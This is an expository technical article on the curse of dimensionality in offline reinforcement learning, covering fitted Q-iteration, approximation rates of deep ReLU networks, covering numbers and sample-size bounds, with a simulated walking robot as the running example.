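# The Curse of Dimensionality in Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks

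## Learning values from logged data when states have many dimensions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning concerned with choosing actions in sequence to collect as much reward as possible over time. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner has only a fixed log of past decisions and their outcomes, and cannot try anything new. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) gives the usual reasons for learning without new data. In adaptive clinical trials, recommendation systems and online education, the environment includes people, who are hard to simulate accurately and can be harmed by an algorithm's experiments, so a log of the system's normal operation may be the only data available.

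Most of the methods below estimate a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from a given action in a given situation. When the situation is described by many numbers, the estimate is usually a deep neural network. But the amount of data needed to estimate a general function of d variables accurately grows exponentially in d. This is the curse of dimensionality, and much of the recent theory of offline reinforcement learning with networks concerns when this exponential growth occurs.

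### A walking robot as a decision process

The example throughout is the Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. It is part of a set of control tasks published in *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018). The physics engine tracks 18 numbers for the robot. The learner receives 24 numbers, which *RLZero* (2024) lists as joint positions and velocities, and outputs six numbers between −1 and 1 that drive the joints. Each time step gives a reward between 0 and 1. In the walking task, the reward is high when the torso is upright, far enough off the ground and moving forward.

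The same software can replace the 24 numbers with a 64×64 colour image, which contains 12,288 numbers, although the robot itself is no more complicated.

A Markov decision process is the formal version of such a task. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, a transition law P(s′ | s, a) for the next state, an expected reward r(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends on the past only through the current state and action. (A single image breaks this, strictly speaking, because a still picture does not show speed. *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) accordingly treats the Walker from pixels as partially observed. A common repair is to feed in several frames at once, which adds still more input numbers.)

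A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random, given the state. Its Q-function is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following π from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}r_{t}\,\Big|\,s_0=s,\ a_0=a\Big].$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, a policy's Q-function is at most H = 1/(1−γ). This bound, called the effective horizon, is also roughly the number of steps that matter, and it equals 100 at the common setting γ = 0.99. The largest Q-function any policy can achieve is $Q^*$, and a policy that always picks the action with the highest $Q^*$ is optimal.

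Q-functions satisfy a consistency condition, which the Bellman operators express. For any guess f of the Q-function,

$$(T^{\pi}f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s',a')\big],\qquad (T^{*}f)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'}f(s',a')\big],$$

where s′ comes from the transition law and, in the left-hand formula, a′ comes from π. $Q^\pi$ is the one function that $T^\pi$ leaves unchanged, and $Q^*$ is the one that $T^*$ leaves unchanged. Applying either operator to two different guesses brings them closer together, shrinking the largest gap between them by at least a factor γ. So one can start from any guess and keep applying the operator. After K rounds the error is at most $\gamma^K$ times what it was, and at γ = 0.99 about 460 rounds cut it by a factor of 100.

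One can evaluate a new policy directly from logged data, without Q-functions, by weighting each trajectory by how much likelier the new policy was to produce it than the logging policy. The weight is a product of one ratio per step. If the logging policy chose between two actions by coin flip and the new policy is deterministic, the weight reaches $2^H$ over $H$ steps, about a million for 20 steps, and the data requirement grows with it. Jiang and Xie call this the curse of horizon. Q-functions avoid it because many different action sequences pass through the same states and can share data. However, learning them requires a regression over the whole space of states and actions, so the data requirement depends on the dimension $d$.

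### Fitted Q-iteration and fitted Q-evaluation

P and r are unknown in a real system, so we cannot apply the Bellman operators exactly. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) and fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) replace each application with a least-squares regression. FQI looks for the best policy, while FQE estimates the value of a given policy. *On Sample Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Deep ReLU Networks* (Nguyen-Tang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) analyses versions of the two algorithms that differ in one line.

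The inputs are n logged transitions $(s_i,a_i,r_i,s_i')$, a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ (here, networks of a given size), a number of rounds K, a starting guess $Q_0$ and, for FQE only, the policy π to evaluate. Round k has two steps:

1. Compute a target for every transition. In FQI it is $y_i=r_i+\gamma\max_{a}Q_{k-1}(s_i',a)$. In FQE it is $y_i=r_i+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q_{k-1}(s_i',a)]$.
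2. Fit the next estimate to the targets: $Q_k=\arg\min_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\frac1n\sum_i\big(f(s_i,a_i)-y_i\big)^2$.

After K rounds, FQI returns the policy that picks the action with the highest $Q_K$ in each state. FQE returns the average of $Q_K$ over starting states and the actions π takes in those states.

The regression works because, given $(s_i,a_i)$, the mean of the target $y_i$ is the Bellman operator applied to $Q_{k-1}$, as long as $Q_{k-1}$ does not depend on that transition. The noise in $y_i$ comes from the randomness of the reward and the next state. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Deep Q-Learning*, ensure this independence by drawing a fresh batch of data for every round, whereas Nguyen-Tang and colleagues reuse the whole log each time, which requires extra work in the proof. Fan and colleagues trace FQI to Ernst and co-authors and its neural version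 to Riedmiller, both in 2005, and treat the deep Q-network that learned to play Atari games as a close relative.

The two analyses also count d differently. Nguyen-Tang and colleagues feed state and action into one network, so d = 24 + 6 = 30 for the Walker. Fan and colleagues assume a finite set of actions and use a separate network for each, so only the state is an input and d = 24. Their d is smaller, but their error bound has the number of actions as a factor, and the Walker's continuous actions would have to be discretized. Even three settings per joint command give 3⁶ = 729 actions.

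### Networks and smooth functions

A ReLU network alternates linear maps with the function σ(u) = max(u, 0), applied to each coordinate:

$$f(x)=W^{(L)}\sigma\big(W^{(L-1)}\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W^{(1)}x+b^{(1)})\cdots)+b^{(L-1)}\big)+b^{(L)}.$$

Four numbers define the network class: the depth L, the width m of the hidden layers, the number S of nonzero entries in the matrices W and vectors b, and a bound B on the entries' magnitude. A network for the Walker with d = 30, L = 3 and m = 256 has 73,985 entries. In the theory most of them can be zero, and S is usually the number that matters. Both analyses also assume that training finds the exact minimiser over the class, which practitioners cannot guarantee for real networks.

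How hard a function is to learn depends on its Hölder smoothness α. A function with α = 1 changes by at most a constant times the distance moved. With α = 2, the same holds for its first derivatives. In general, α = q + s, where q is a whole number and 0 < s ≤ 1, and every partial derivative of order q changes by at most $C\|x-z\|^{s}$ between any two points x and z.

Hölder smoothness requires the same smoothness everywhere, which is a strict condition for a value function. The Walker's value probably varies gently over most upright postures and steeply around those from which it can no longer avoid falling. Besov smoothness is a looser condition that measures roughness on average over the space, so a function can be spiky in some places and smooth in others and still have smoothness α.

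### Why averaging over neighbours fails

One way to estimate a smooth function is to average the observations near the point of interest. *Learning theory from first principles* (Bach, 2020) analyzes the simplest version, which divides the $d$-dimensional unit cube into $h^{-d}$ small cubes of side $h$ and averages within each. With $n$ observations, each average has a variance of order $1/(nh^{d})$. The function varies by about $h$ inside a cube, which adds a squared bias of order $h^2$. The two balance at $h = n^{-1/(d+2)}$, giving a squared error of order $n^{-2/(d+2)}$.

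This is impractical for the Walker's 24 numbers, because even cutting each coordinate in half gives 2²⁴ cubes, almost 17 million. A log of 100,000 transitions, the standard size in the Walker data sets discussed below, would leave more than 99% of them empty.

Choosing the nearest points instead of fixed cubes does not help either, because in high dimensions even the nearest points are far away. For points spread evenly through a ball of radius 1, Pleiss (2025, *Lecture 11*) calculates that the nearest tenth lie within $0.1^{1/d}$ of the centre, which is 0.32 in two dimensions, 0.79 in ten and 0.98 in a hundred. By the same formula, the single nearest of 100,000 points in 24 dimensions is typically about 0.62 away. Halving that distance would take 2²⁴ times as much data.

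### The classical rate

In 1982 Stone, in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, settled how well any method at all can do. For a target with smoothness α in d variables, the best squared error that an estimator can guarantee over the whole class is of order

$$n^{-\frac{2\alpha}{2\alpha+d}},\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad n\approx\varepsilon^{-2-d/\alpha}$$

samples for a root-mean-square error of ε. This is the minimax rate, and cleverer averaging cannot beat it. Deep networks cannot beat it either, though with S tuned to n they reach it up to logarithmic factors. The table takes α = 2 and ε = 0.1 and ignores constants.

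| Input | d | Samples n |
|---|---|---|
| A small control problem | 4 | 10⁴ |
| Walker, state only | 24 | 10¹⁴ |
| Walker, state and action | 30 | 10¹⁷ |
| A larger robot | 100 | 10⁵² |
| Walker as one 64×64 colour image | 12,288 | 10⁶¹⁴⁶ |

The error here is on a scale where Q runs from 0 to 1. For the Walker at γ = 0.99, Q can reach 100, so an ε of 0.1 is an error of about 10. At d = 24, halving the squared error takes 128 times as much data, compared with twice as much in linear regression for any d.

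These figures are rough estimates, because the constants can also depend on d. *Phase transitions in nonparametric regressions* (2021) points out that the classical rate assumes a fixed d while n goes to infinity, and that it can understate the error when n is not large enough. The rate depends on the ratio d/α, so the required sample size would drop back to 10⁴ if the target had α = 12 in 24 dimensions.

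Stone's theorem covers regression from noisy observations of the target function, but logged data contain no such observations of $Q^*$. In *Offline Deep Q\* Estimation with Diffusion Models*, Chen, Jiao and colleagues (2026) proved that the rate still holds as a lower bound. No method can guarantee a root-mean-square error for $Q^*$ below order $n^{-\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, where d is the combined dimension of state and action and α is now the smoothness of the reward and transition densities. Their own method, which learns those densities with diffusion models and then solves for $Q^*$, guarantees only a slower rate in which the state dimension counts twice. For the Walker, this raises the dimension in the rate from 30 to 54 and the corresponding sample size from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁹. The paper does not establish whether a better method could close this gap.

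Yet methods can learn from far less data. Pleiss reports that nearest-neighbour classification of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image, is 97.3% accurate with 60,000 examples. He attributes this to low-dimensional structure in real data, but concedes that the explanation is hard to formalize. Shen and Yang (2021), in *Theoretically Principled Deep RL Acceleration via Nearest Neighbor Function Approximation*, give an example from online reinforcement learning. A 20×20 image has 400 dimensions, but if it shows a car with five physical properties, five numbers may be enough to describe it. The minimax rate describes the worst function in a very large class. Since that rate is optimal, *On the rate of convergence of an over-parametrized deep neural network* (2025) concludes that only further assumptions about the function's structure can get around it.

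### Network size, sample size and coverage

Three different quantities can grow exponentially with d, although papers sometimes refer to a single curse of dimensionality. An assumption that limits the growth of one does not necessarily limit the growth of the others.

Network size is the number of nonzero weights a network needs to approximate $Q^*$ to within ε, and it does not depend on the data. Sample size is the number n of transitions needed to pick a good network out of the class, given that one exists. A larger class can fit noise in more ways and so needs more data, but even if a small network approximates $Q^*$ well, a modest log may not be enough to find it.

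Data coverage describes which states and actions the transitions include. A million transitions of the Walker lying on the floor contain very little information about walking, and a billion more like them would not help. The theory measures coverage with the concentrability κ, a bound on how many times more often a policy visits any region of states and actions than that region appears in the data.

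Results on the Walker, a simulated robot, show how much coverage matters when the state dimension and the amount of data are fixed. In *Challenges and Opportunities in Offline Reinforcement Learning from Visual Observations*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022) built logs of 100,000 image transitions from policies of different quality and scored learners from 0 to 100. A Q-learner with a penalty for straying from the logged actions scored 5.5 on the log of random actions and 68.4 on the expert's log. A method that learns a model of the robot and trains its policy inside that model scored 28.7 on the random log but 4.8 on the expert's. A likely reason is that the expert almost never stumbles, so the model had little chance to learn what happens after a stumble.

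## How many weights a ReLU network needs to approximate a smooth function

Suppose we knew the Walker's $Q^*$ exactly and only wanted a ReLU network that reproduces it to within ε. *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks* (Yarotsky, 2016) gives the standard estimate of the network's size and constructs such a network explicitly. For any function with smoothness α on the d-dimensional unit cube, Yarotsky's network with S weights has an error of order $S^{-\alpha/d}$, up to logarithmic factors. This error is the largest gap anywhere on the cube, a stricter measure than the root-mean-square error used so far. Mathematicians have since sharpened the result several times, most recently in October 2026, but most of the newer proofs follow the original plan.

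### Squaring with a sawtooth

A ReLU network computes only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot square a number exactly. It can come very close with few units, though. The starting point is a hat-shaped function made of three ReLU units,

$$g(x)=2\sigma(x)-4\sigma(x-\tfrac12)+2\sigma(x-1),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 on the first half of the unit interval and falls back to 0 on the second. Now feed the output of g into another copy of g. While x runs from 0 to ½, the first copy runs through the whole interval from 0 to 1, so the second copy draws a complete hat. It draws another one while the first copy comes back down. After k copies the result, $g_k$, is a sawtooth with $2^{k-1}$ teeth, made from only 3k units. Yarotsky took this function from earlier work by Telgarsky and noticed that it can be used for squaring.

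To see how, approximate x² by straight lines between points on the curve at spacing h. Each line lies above the curve, by h²/4 at its midpoint. Halving the spacing means pulling the line down by h²/4 at every midpoint, and the amount is the same in every interval because x² has the same curvature everywhere. The correction is therefore a sawtooth, and J rounds of it give

$$f_J(x)=x-\sum_{k=1}^{J}\frac{g_k(x)}{4^k},\qquad |f_J(x)-x^2|\le 4^{-(J+1)}.$$

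Each extra layer divides the error by four. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) shows that width 5 and depth ⌈½ log₂(1/ε)⌉ + 1 are enough for an error of ε. An error of one in a million therefore takes a depth of 11 and fewer than 300 weights. A network with a single hidden layer gets only one kink per unit, so it needs several hundred units for the same accuracy. Reducing the error to one in a trillion requires making the single layer a thousand times wider but the deep network only about twice as deep.

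### From squares to local polynomials

Multiplication follows from the identity

$$xy=\tfrac12\big((x+y)^2-x^2-y^2\big),$$

so three squaring networks make an approximate multiplier, whose size still grows only like log(1/ε). Yarotsky arranges it so that the output is exactly zero whenever one of the inputs is zero. Chained multipliers give products of many factors, and hence polynomials.

The rest of the construction covers the cube with local polynomials. For a whole number α it goes as follows:

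1. Lay a grid over the cube with M intervals along each coordinate. It has $(M+1)^d$ grid points.
2. At each grid point, take the Taylor polynomial of the target of degree α − 1. For α = 2 this is the tangent plane.
3. Multiply each polynomial by a bump that equals 1 near its grid point and 0 from one grid step away. The bump is a product of d trapezoids, one per coordinate, and a few ReLU units compute each trapezoid exactly. The bumps add up to 1 everywhere.
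4. Add up all the products.

For the Walker with d = 30 and α = 2, each term of the sum is a product of at most 31 factors. At any given input, at most $2^d$ bumps are nonzero. The multipliers output exactly zero for every term whose bump is zero, so small errors from billions of distant cells do not accumulate in the last step.

If the target's derivatives up to order α are at most 1, Taylor's theorem bounds the error of the sum by $(2^d d^\alpha/\alpha!)\,M^{-\alpha}$. The network's weights are fixed, except those that hold the target's Taylor coefficients.

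### Counting the cells

For an error of ε the grid spacing must be about $\varepsilon^{1/\alpha}$, so the grid has about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ cells. Every cell has its own coefficients, and in Yarotsky's network also its own multipliers. The total is

$$S\approx\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}\log(1/\varepsilon),\qquad\text{or, up to logarithms,}\qquad \varepsilon\approx S^{-\alpha/d}.$$

Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk (2019), in *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks*, removed the logarithm. Their network looks up the coefficients for the cell that contains the input and evaluates the polynomial only once. They also extended the result to fractional α.

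The table takes α = 2 and ε = 0.1 and ignores constants, as the table of sample sizes did.

| Input | d | Weights S | Factor in S that halves the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small control problem | 4 | 10² | 4 |
| Walker, state only | 24 | 10¹² | 4,096 |
| Walker, state and action | 30 | 10¹⁵ | 32,768 |
| A larger robot | 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 10¹⁵ |
| Walker as one 64×64 colour image | 12,288 | 10⁶¹⁴⁴ | 10¹⁸⁵⁰ |

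By the same formula, the Walker network with 73,985 entries has an error of about 0.47 on a scale where Q runs from 0 to 1, about the same as the constant function ½.

Constants in the error bound increase the number of weights further. With d = 30 and α = 2, the factor $2^d d^\alpha/\alpha!$ is about 5 × 10¹¹, so Yarotsky's construction needs about three million intervals per coordinate and 10¹⁹⁵ cells instead of 10¹⁵. Newer constructions need far fewer weights, but a factor C in the error still multiplies the number of weights by $C^{d/\alpha}$, which is large in high dimension. With d = 30 and α = 2, a factor of 2 in the error requires 32,768 times as many weights.

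*Deep Q-Learning on Hölder Spaces* (Qi, 2026) points out that treating all coordinates alike can also be too pessimistic for Q-functions. It studies continuous-time control problems where random noise pushes the state in every direction. In that setting, a Bellman update produces a function that has more than two derivatives in the state but is only Lipschitz (α = 1) in the action, so a grid can be coarse in the state coordinates and fine in the action coordinates. For a Walker with that kind of noise, 24 state dimensions and 6 action dimensions, the rough count would be $\varepsilon^{-(24/2+6/1)}$, or 10¹⁸ cells at ε = 0.1, compared with 10³⁰ assuming only Lipschitz smoothness in all 30 coordinates. The exponent still grows with both the state and action dimensions.

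### A lower bound from sign patterns

Yarotsky also proved, by a counting argument, that no ReLU network can do much better. He places $M^d$ points in the cube, at least $1/M$ apart, and puts a smooth bump on each. The smoothness condition limits the height of a bump of width $1/M$ to order $M^{-\alpha}$. Each bump can be present or absent, which gives $2^{M^d}$ different functions in the class.

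Suppose a single architecture, with suitable weights, can approximate each of these functions to within a third of a bump's height. Then checking whether the output exceeds half that height at each of the $M^d$ points shows which bumps are present. So the architecture can produce every yes/no pattern on these points by changing its weights. The largest number of points for which this is possible is the architecture's VC dimension, a standard measure of capacity.

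A network with few weights has a small VC dimension. At a fixed input, the output is a piecewise polynomial function of the weights, and a limited number of polynomials in S variables can divide the space of weights into only so many regions with different signs. For S weights this gives a VC dimension of at most order S². Hence $M^d$ is at most of order S², and since ε is of order $M^{-\alpha}$,

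$$S\ \ge\ c\,\varepsilon^{-d/(2\alpha)}.$$

This exponent is half the one in the construction. If the depth grows no faster than a power of log(1/ε), as it does in Yarotsky's construction, the lower bound improves to match the construction up to logarithmic factors. The VC dimension of a network with L layers is at most of order S·L·log S, so S must then be at least $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ up to these factors.

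A different argument, which Yarotsky takes from DeVore and co-authors (1989), applies at any depth. If the weights must vary continuously with the target function, then S is again at least of order $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$. This bound holds for every approximation scheme with S parameters, including those that aren't networks.

Designing the architecture for the particular target saves a factor of log(1/ε) in weights when the target is a Lipschitz function of one variable. But Yarotsky constructed a single function with smoothness α for which even networks designed for that function need at least about $\varepsilon^{-d/(9\alpha)}$ units at arbitrarily small errors. This exponent is smaller than the one for a fixed architecture and is still proportional to d.

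### Many digits in one weight

Very deep networks can reach the larger of the two exponents. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, showed for Lipschitz functions that extremely deep and narrow networks reach an error of order $S^{-2/d}$, and that no ReLU network can improve on the exponent. Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk then proved the rate $S^{-2\alpha/d}$ for every α. Siegel (2022), in *Optimal Approximation Rates for Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, extended it to Besov and the closely related Sobolev classes. Siegel's networks have a fixed width of 25d + 31, or 781 for the Walker, and only their depth grows.

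The idea is to use one weight as a storage device for a long string of digits. For a Lipschitz target, Yarotsky's network works in this way:

1. A coarse grid with about S cells gives a first approximation.
2. Each coarse cell contains a finer grid with about S cells of its own. The remaining error changes between neighbouring fine cells by at most one small step, so a single digit (down, same or up) records each change.
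3. The network holds all the digits for one coarse cell in one weight, as a number written in base 3.
4. For a given input, a first part of the network finds the right coarse cell and passes on its weight. A long, narrow second part then reads the digits one after another. It multiplies the number by 3, takes off the whole part as the next digit, and repeats.

Reading S digits takes about S layers of constant width, and therefore only about S weights. The network stores about S² digits, so its effective grid spacing is $S^{-2/d}$ instead of $S^{-1/d}$. For smoother targets, the digits encode Taylor coefficients.

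At α = 2 and ε = 0.1, this reduces the count for the Walker's 24 state numbers from 10¹² weights to 10⁶. However, each weight needs about 10⁶ bits, whereas the usual number formats have 32 or fewer, so the total is 10¹² bits, or 125 gigabytes. Any method needs about $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$ bits to specify a function of smoothness α to within ε, so great depth reduces the number of weights but not the total number of bits. That total is 125 terabytes for 30 inputs and 10⁵⁰ bits for 100 inputs. The number of weights also grows exponentially with d, with half the exponent, so a robot with 100 inputs still needs 10²⁵ weights.

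Siegel concludes that the fast rate makes numerical computation inherently unstable, because the weights need more and more digits as the network grows. DeVore and co-authors showed that any rate better than $S^{-\alpha/d}$ also requires a discontinuous assignment of weights, so a slight change in the target can make the weights jump. Gradient descent adjusts weights in small steps, so there is little reason to expect it to find such weights.

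*Three Quantization Regimes for ReLU Networks* (Ou, Schenkel and Bölcskei, 2024) studies how well ReLU networks of a given shape with b-bit weights can approximate Lipschitz functions of one variable. As b grows, the best possible error falls exponentially at first, then only like a power of b, and finally stops improving. The paper also shows how to convert a network with high-precision weights into a deeper one that computes the same function with low-precision weights. A designer can therefore replace precision with depth, but the extra layers also take bits to store.

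### The exact rate

In October 2026 the question for ordinary smooth functions was largely settled by Nagler (2026), in *Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks*. For every α and d, networks of width m and depth L, up to constant factors, with no weight larger than 1, have a worst-case error of order

$$(m^2L^2\log m)^{-\alpha/d}.$$

Nagler proves a matching lower bound, which holds even when the weights can grow like a power of the width. Earlier results for α > 1 either lost logarithmic factors or needed weights that grow exponentially with depth.

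Two technical advances made this possible. The first keeps the weights small. A network that extracts binary digits has to distinguish neighbouring numbers with different leading digits, which takes a ramp with a slope of $2^k$ for k stored digits. Ou and colleagues write the same digits in base 3 and never use the digit 2. This leaves a gap between numbers that start with 0 and numbers that start with 1, so a slope of 6 is enough for a string of any length. Each weight still has on the order of L log m digits.

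The second advance, which is Nagler's own, is to compress the Taylor coefficients. Stored separately, each coefficient needs more digits as the grid gets finer. But for a smooth function, each coefficient can be approximately predicted from the previous ones. Nagler therefore stores only the small correction to each prediction, which takes one digit of fixed range, and the network rebuilds the coefficients as it decodes these corrections.

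Nagler leaves open whether very large weights could improve the rate when the depth exceeds every power of the width. The new result establishes the formula as the exact rate for networks with bounded weights, but the exponent is still α/d, and only the squares on width and depth ease the dependence on d. The result also removes the last logarithmic factors from the classical regression rate for these networks, a step that depends on how network size relates to sample size.

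### What depth buys

A network of width m and depth L has about m²L weights, so Nagler's formula gives an error of about $(S\cdot L)^{-\alpha/d}$, ignoring the logarithmic factor. Multiplying the depth by some factor at a fixed number of weights reduces the error as much as multiplying the number of weights by that factor at a fixed depth. In high dimension, neither reduces it much. The Walker network has 73,985 weights, with depth 3 and width 256, and the formula gives it an error of 0.44 at α = 2. For a network with the same number of weights but width 70 and depth 15, the formula gives 0.40.

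Depth brings an exponential gain only in computing curved functions such as x² or a product, as the sawtooth showed. Yarotsky proved that a network with a fixed number of layers L, counting input and output, needs at least about $\varepsilon^{-1/(2(L-2))}$ units to approximate any twice-differentiable function that is not linear. With three hidden layers this is $\varepsilon^{-1/6}$, which exceeds the number of cells, $\varepsilon^{-d/\alpha}$, only if α is more than six times d. For the Walker's 30 inputs, the Q-function would need over 180 bounded derivatives.

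For ordinary smooth functions, the depth does not have to grow with the accuracy. Yarotsky's first construction used a depth of order log(1/ε), but Nagler's reaches the optimal exponent at a fixed depth that depends only on α and d, and only its width grows. A general smooth function needs many weights because it has many local pieces that are largely unrelated, and a network must store them all, however many layers it has. Depth can matter much more for functions with special structure, such as those composed of functions of a few variables each.

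### Other activation functions

Yarotsky showed that a network with any continuous piecewise linear activation can be rewritten as a ReLU network of the same depth, and vice versa, with the number of weights growing by at most a constant factor. For activations with one breakpoint, such as the leaky ReLU (which has a small slope for negative inputs instead of a slope of zero), that factor is at most four in either direction. The sawtooth, the multipliers, the grid of polynomials and the lower bounds therefore all carry over to these activations.

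Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk extended the equivalence to piecewise polynomial activations, which have the same best exponent, 2α/d. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) finds that networks attain the standard rates for Besov functions with any non-affine activation that meets a regularity condition from mathematical logic.

Some unusual activations seem to avoid the curse of dimensionality altogether. With a periodic activation such as the sine, Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk obtain an error that falls almost exponentially in the number of weights. Letting some units round down to the nearest whole number also seems to work. *Layer-wise Geometric Approximation Rates for Deep Networks* (2026) cites such a construction, with width max(d, 5N + 13) and depth 64dL + 3, whose error for functions with Lipschitz constant 1 is at most $3\sqrt d\,N^{-\sqrt L}$. N and L are free parameters, and neither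 has to grow exponentially with d. With d = 30, N = 10 and L = 5, the error is below 0.1 and the network has about 39 million weights.

Like the very deep ReLU networks, these networks store many bits in each weight, but to a more extreme degree. In the periodic construction, one weight encodes the whole target function. In the rounding network, by the same rough count as before, the 39 million weights must store about 10³⁰ bits in total, or more than 10²² bits each.

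## Covering numbers: from network size to sample size

In each round of fitted Q-iteration, least squares fits a network to targets $y_i=f_0(x_i)+\text{noise}$ at the logged state-action pairs $x_i$, where $f_0$ is the Bellman operator applied to the previous estimate. The approximation results bound the distance from $f_0$ to the best network in the class, but least squares may pick a different network that fits the noise. This becomes more likely as the class grows.

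The covering number $\mathcal N(\delta)$ of a class of networks is the smallest number of functions such that every network in the class lies within δ of one of them everywhere on the input cube. Its base-2 logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify a network's function to within δ, so the long strings of digits that very deep networks store in their weights count towards it.

### Counting sparse networks

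*Adaptivity of deep ReLU network for learning* (Suzuki, 2018) bounds the covering number of the class of ReLU networks with depth L, width m, S nonzero weights and weight bound B ≥ 1 by rounding every weight and counting the rounded networks.

1. Take two networks whose nonzero weights sit in the same places and differ by at most η. Swap the weights of one for those of the other, one layer at a time. The numbers that enter layer k are at most $(B(m+1))^{k-1}$, so swapping that layer moves its output by at most $\eta B^{k-1}(m+1)^k$. Each later layer magnifies this change by at most Bm. Over all L layers, the output moves by at most $\eta L B^{L-1}(m+1)^L$.
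2. Choose η so that this total equals δ. A grid that puts every weight within η of a grid point then needs about $B/\eta=LB^L(m+1)^L/\delta$ points between −B and B.
3. Count the ways to place the S nonzero weights. A network with T entries has at most $T^S$ of them, and T is at most about $L(m+1)^2$.
4. Multiply the two counts and take logarithms.

The result, in Suzuki's form, is

$$\log\mathcal N(\delta)\ \le\ 2SL\,\log\frac{LB(m+1)}{\delta}.$$

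The log covering number of the class is S times L, up to a logarithmic factor. The factor L appears because every extra layer can magnify a rounding error by a factor of B(m+1), so every weight must be specified to more digits. The bound B appears only inside the logarithm.

The Walker network has 73,985 weights, depth 3 and width 256. If all its weights are nonzero, B = 1 and δ = 0.01, a change in the weights can grow by a factor of about 51 million before it reaches the output. The grid spacing must therefore be a few ten-billionths, so each weight can take any of about five billion values, or about 32 bits. The natural logarithm of the covering number is then about 1.65 million.

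Arguments of this kind give only upper bounds, and a cleverer covering might have turned out to be far smaller. Ou and Bölcskei (2024), in *Covering Numbers for Deep ReLU Networks with Applications to Function Approximation*, proved that it cannot be, at least for fully connected networks. When width and depth are at least 60, $\log\mathcal N(\delta)$ equals

$$m^2L\,\log\frac{(m+1)^LB^L}{\delta}$$

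up to constant factors. The constants in the proof are 30 above and about 10⁻⁸ below, so the theorem settles how the covering number grows with m, L and B but not its actual value.

The lower bound comes from constructing many networks that all differ from one another by more than δ. Half of the layers compute a piecewise linear function with about m²L breakpoints, and the other half multiply it by a factor that grows exponentially with L. The function can then take exponentially many distinguishable heights at every breakpoint, so the extra digits per weight in step 2 are needed.

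### From covering number to prediction error

A result known as an oracle inequality connects this count to the data. It compares the estimate with the one an oracle would choose, meaning someone who knew $f_0$ and could pick the best network in the class. Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, proves a version for Gaussian noise of variance 1. If $f_0$ and all networks in the class $\mathcal F$ take values between 0 and 1, one form of it is

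$$\mathbb E\|\hat f-f_0\|^2\ \le\ 4\Big[\inf_{f\in\mathcal F}\|f-f_0\|^2+\frac{18\log\mathcal N(\delta)+72}{n}+32\,\delta+\Delta\Big].$$

Here $\hat f$ is the fitted network and $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the squared error averaged over the distribution that generated the log. Δ is how much the fitted network's average squared error on the log exceeds the lowest in the class, so it is zero for an exact least-squares fit. With δ = 1/n, the bound reduces to the squared approximation error plus the logarithm of the covering number divided by n, up to constants.

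The proof starts from the fact that $\hat f$ fits the targets at least as well as the best network does. Write e² for the squared error of $\hat f$ at the logged inputs and a² for that of the best network. Expanding the squares gives

$$e^2\ \le\ a^2+\frac2n\sum_i \text{noise}_i\,\big(\hat f(x_i)-f_0(x_i)\big)$$

on average. For a function fixed in advance, the noise would cancel and the sum would have mean zero. But $\hat f$ depends on the noise, so it may be exactly the function that follows the noise best.

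The covering number limits how well any function can fit the noise. Replacing $\hat f$ with the nearest of the $\mathcal N$ covering functions changes the sum very little. For each covering function, the sum divided by its natural scale is a standard Gaussian variable, and the largest square among $\mathcal N$ such variables averages at most $3\log\mathcal N+1$. This bound is about 42 for a million covering functions and only 84 for a trillion. The noise term is therefore at most about $2ec$, where $c^2=(3\log\mathcal N+1)/n$.

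The noise term contains e, so it shrinks as the estimate improves. The inequality e² ≤ a² + 2ec implies e² ≤ 2a² + 4c². Ignoring the factor e would leave an error of order c, which is much larger than c² when n is large. The last step extends the bound from the logged inputs to new inputs from the same distribution. It applies Bernstein's inequality, which bounds how far an average deviates from its mean, to each covering function and adds another term of order $\log\mathcal N/n$.

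The noise in Bellman targets is not Gaussian, and its size varies across states. Schmidt-Hieber remarks that the proof generalizes easily to other noise distributions, and bounded targets are, if anything, easier to handle. A bigger restriction for offline learning is that the inequality averages the error over the log's own distribution, so it gives no bound on the error in states that the log rarely contains.

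For the Walker network above and a log of 100,000 transitions, $\log\mathcal N/n$ is above 16 before any constants, although no squared error can exceed 1 on this scale. The inequality therefore gives no guarantee for networks and logs of ordinary size. It is useful mainly for working out how fast the error can fall as n grows, if the network size grows with it.

### The best size for a given log

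For a target with smoothness α, a network with S weights has a squared approximation error of order $S^{-2\alpha/d}$. The log covering number is about S when the depth grows only logarithmically, so, ignoring logarithms and constants, the bound is

$$S^{-2\alpha/d}+\frac Sn .$$

The first term falls as the network grows, and the second rises. They are equal at $S=n^{d/(2\alpha+d)}$, where the squared error is $n^{-2\alpha/(2\alpha+d)}$, Stone's minimax rate. The table shows $S$ and the squared error for a million transitions and α = 2.

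| Input | d | Best number of weights S | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small control problem | 4 | 1,000 | 0.001 |
| Walker, state only | 24 | 139,000 | 0.14 |
| Walker, state and action | 30 | 197,000 | 0.20 |
| A larger robot | 100 | 588,000 | 0.59 |

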